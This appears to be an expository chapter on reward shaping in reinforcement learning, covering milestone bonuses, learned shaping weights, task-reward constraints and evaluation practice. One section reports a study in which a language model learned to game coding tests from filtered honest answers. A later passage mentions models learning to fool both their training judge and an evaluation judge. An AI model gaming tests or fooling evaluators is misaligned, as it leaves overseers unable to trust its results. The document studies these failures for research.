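An agent that circles loses some reward because it has to spend some of its actions turning. But it starts collecting reward immediately, whereas the reward for reaching the goal is discounted and comes only after the agent has found the goal.

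Rewarding a milestone only once removes the incentive to repeat it. For example, a reward function could give the agent 0.2 the first time it picks up the key in an episode and record the pickup. Without that record, the agent could collect another 0.2 each time it dropped the key and picked it up again.

Milestone rewards can still change which route is best. Suppose the door is already open and the goal is 10 steps away, while fetching the key first takes 10 steps and leaves another 10 to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. The detour is worth 0.2 × 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹, or about 1.01, so the agent does best by collecting a key it doesn't need. Rewarding the key through a potential function would remove this preference.

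Wang and colleagues argue against repeated bonuses using reasoning and example, but they did not train matched agents whose rewards differed only in whether the bonus repeated, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their results show how much the choice of reward function can matter. In DoorKey, agents trained without shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents with a reward function written in one attempt averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. When the researchers trained agents on five generated functions, with five seeds each, differences between the functions explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%). In another task, where the agent must cross a gap in a strip of lava, shaping lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

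### Learning to hack from honest answers

Even a reward with no errors may distort what a model learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner instructed a language model to game the tests on coding problems and discarded every answer that did so. They then trained the model on the remaining, honest answers, with the instruction removed. After training, the model gamed tests more often than before.

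Their explanation is that the honest answers still contained more reasoning about gaming than the model would normally produce. The labels judged only the outcome, so training reinforced that reasoning along with the correct solutions. GRPO with an outcome reward has the same limitation, because it treats every word of an answer alike.

The experiment is narrow because the model learned by imitating selected answers, not from rewards during trial and error, and those answers were generated under an instruction that encouraged cheating. One would not normally expect training on correct answers to have this effect. But a designer who temporarily encourages a behaviour to get more varied attempts could reinforce it even if it is never rewarded.

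### Learning how much weight to give the shaping reward

Designers can fade a shaping reward according to a fixed schedule, but that requires them to guess when it stops being useful. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the agent learn a weight for each state and action instead:

training reward = task reward + z(s, a) × shaping reward.

Training alternates between improving the policy on the combined reward, with the weights z held fixed, and adjusting the weights to increase the task reward that the policy earns. A shaping reward's weight rises if the actions it encourages bring more task reward and falls if they bring less. The weight can become negative, which turns a penalty into a bonus.

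Hu and colleagues tested three versions of this method on a pole balanced on a cart. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and a perfect policy kept it up for 200 steps. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, PPO reached about 170 steps. A helpful shaping reward for pushes that straightened the pole raised this to nearly 200, with or without learned weights.

The researchers also reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalized straightening the pole. Agents that added it at full strength performed poorly throughout training. The learned weights became negative, and the three methods reached about 130, 180 and 180 steps in the version with continuously variable force. New agents that started with these learned weights did better than PPO without shaping. The averages cover 20 runs per method, so this is good evidence that an agent can detect and reverse a consistently harmful reward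 in a simple task.

Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder for the agents to ignore. With the fixed set of pushes, all three methods reached about 150 steps. This beat the other shaping methods but fell short of the 170 steps PPO had reached without shaping rewards, so learning the weights reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

When the shaping reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, a single learned weight for the whole task worked better and faster than the more flexible option of separate weights for different states. Separate weights had an advantage only when Hu and colleagues made the reward helpful if the pole leaned one way and harmful if it leaned the other.

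The pole also falls often at first, so the agent soon learns which weights are bad. Where task reward is rare, the method can do little until the agent has found some, a weakness it shares with Nguyen and Nguyen's weights for a curiosity bonus. Changing the weights also keeps changing the reward the policy is trained to maximize, and the effect on learning is as uncertain as that of a changing potential.

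### Putting the task reward first

Another approach is to let the agent pursue a shaping reward only if doing so does not reduce its task reward. In 2022 Eric Chen, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues applied this idea to exploration bonuses. Their method requires a policy trained on both rewards to do as well on the task as one trained on the task reward alone. If the policy trained on both falls behind, the method gives the task reward more weight. They reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games without tuning the bonus by hand for each game.

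This constraint is weak when the policy used for comparison performs poorly. In a game where the agent trained on the task reward alone scores zero, any policy that also scores zero satisfies the constraint, however badly the bonus distorts its behavior. The constraint therefore protects least at the start of a hard exploration problem, when the bonus has the most influence.

Which quantity the designer constrains also matters. Hu and colleagues gave simulated robots a shaping reward for applying little force, which conflicts with moving fast. They compared their method with reward constrained policy optimization, which was designed to maximize the task reward while keeping a quantity such as force within a limit. On a one-legged hopping robot, two versions of the learned weights led to far more task reward than the constrained method. This is expected because the constrained method requires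 low force, while the learned weights let the agent abandon it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about constraints that protect the task reward.

Egashira and colleagues gave the task reward priority on some training steps by using a perfect checker, and used a faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten restored most of the learning when the error had only caused a plateau. The "python" error still led to collapse at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

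In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger even when their accuracy recovered, because they learned to include it in correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and so produced no updates, which meant that only the steps with the perfect checker trained the model. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the habit, which could cause problems if a later task made the trigger conflict with a correct answer.

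### Evaluating without the shaping reward

The simplest safeguard is to score the agent on the task reward alone. Without this check in the experiments above, the rising scores of Tiwari and colleagues' model would have looked like progress, and so would the returns of the agent that walked in circles. The check detects distortion but does not correct it, and it is mainly useful for deciding when to stop training or which saved version of the agent to keep.

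An evaluation can reveal that a reward has distorted learning only if it does not share the reward's mistakes. A team that trained a model on weak programming tests and evaluated it on the same tests would count the same buggy programs as correct. Even a separate judge may not be independent enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which language models learned to fool both the judge they were trained on and the stronger judge that researchers used for evaluation.

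Wang and colleagues used an automatic alarm that flagged a reward function when the agent's average shaped return was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%. This rule catches agents that collect bonuses without finishing the task, but it can also flag agents that are making slow but useful progress. Simulated running tasks have no defined point of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero for them. The alarm went off every time, and the language model then removed useful parts of the reward.

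Switching off the shaping reward and continuing to train is a stronger test because it shows whether the agent can recover. Recovery depends on whether the distorted policy still reaches situations that distinguish good actions from bad ones. Pham and colleagues' agents recovered from a reversed bonus once it had faded, but Wang's household agents, which had stopped completing any tasks, did not.
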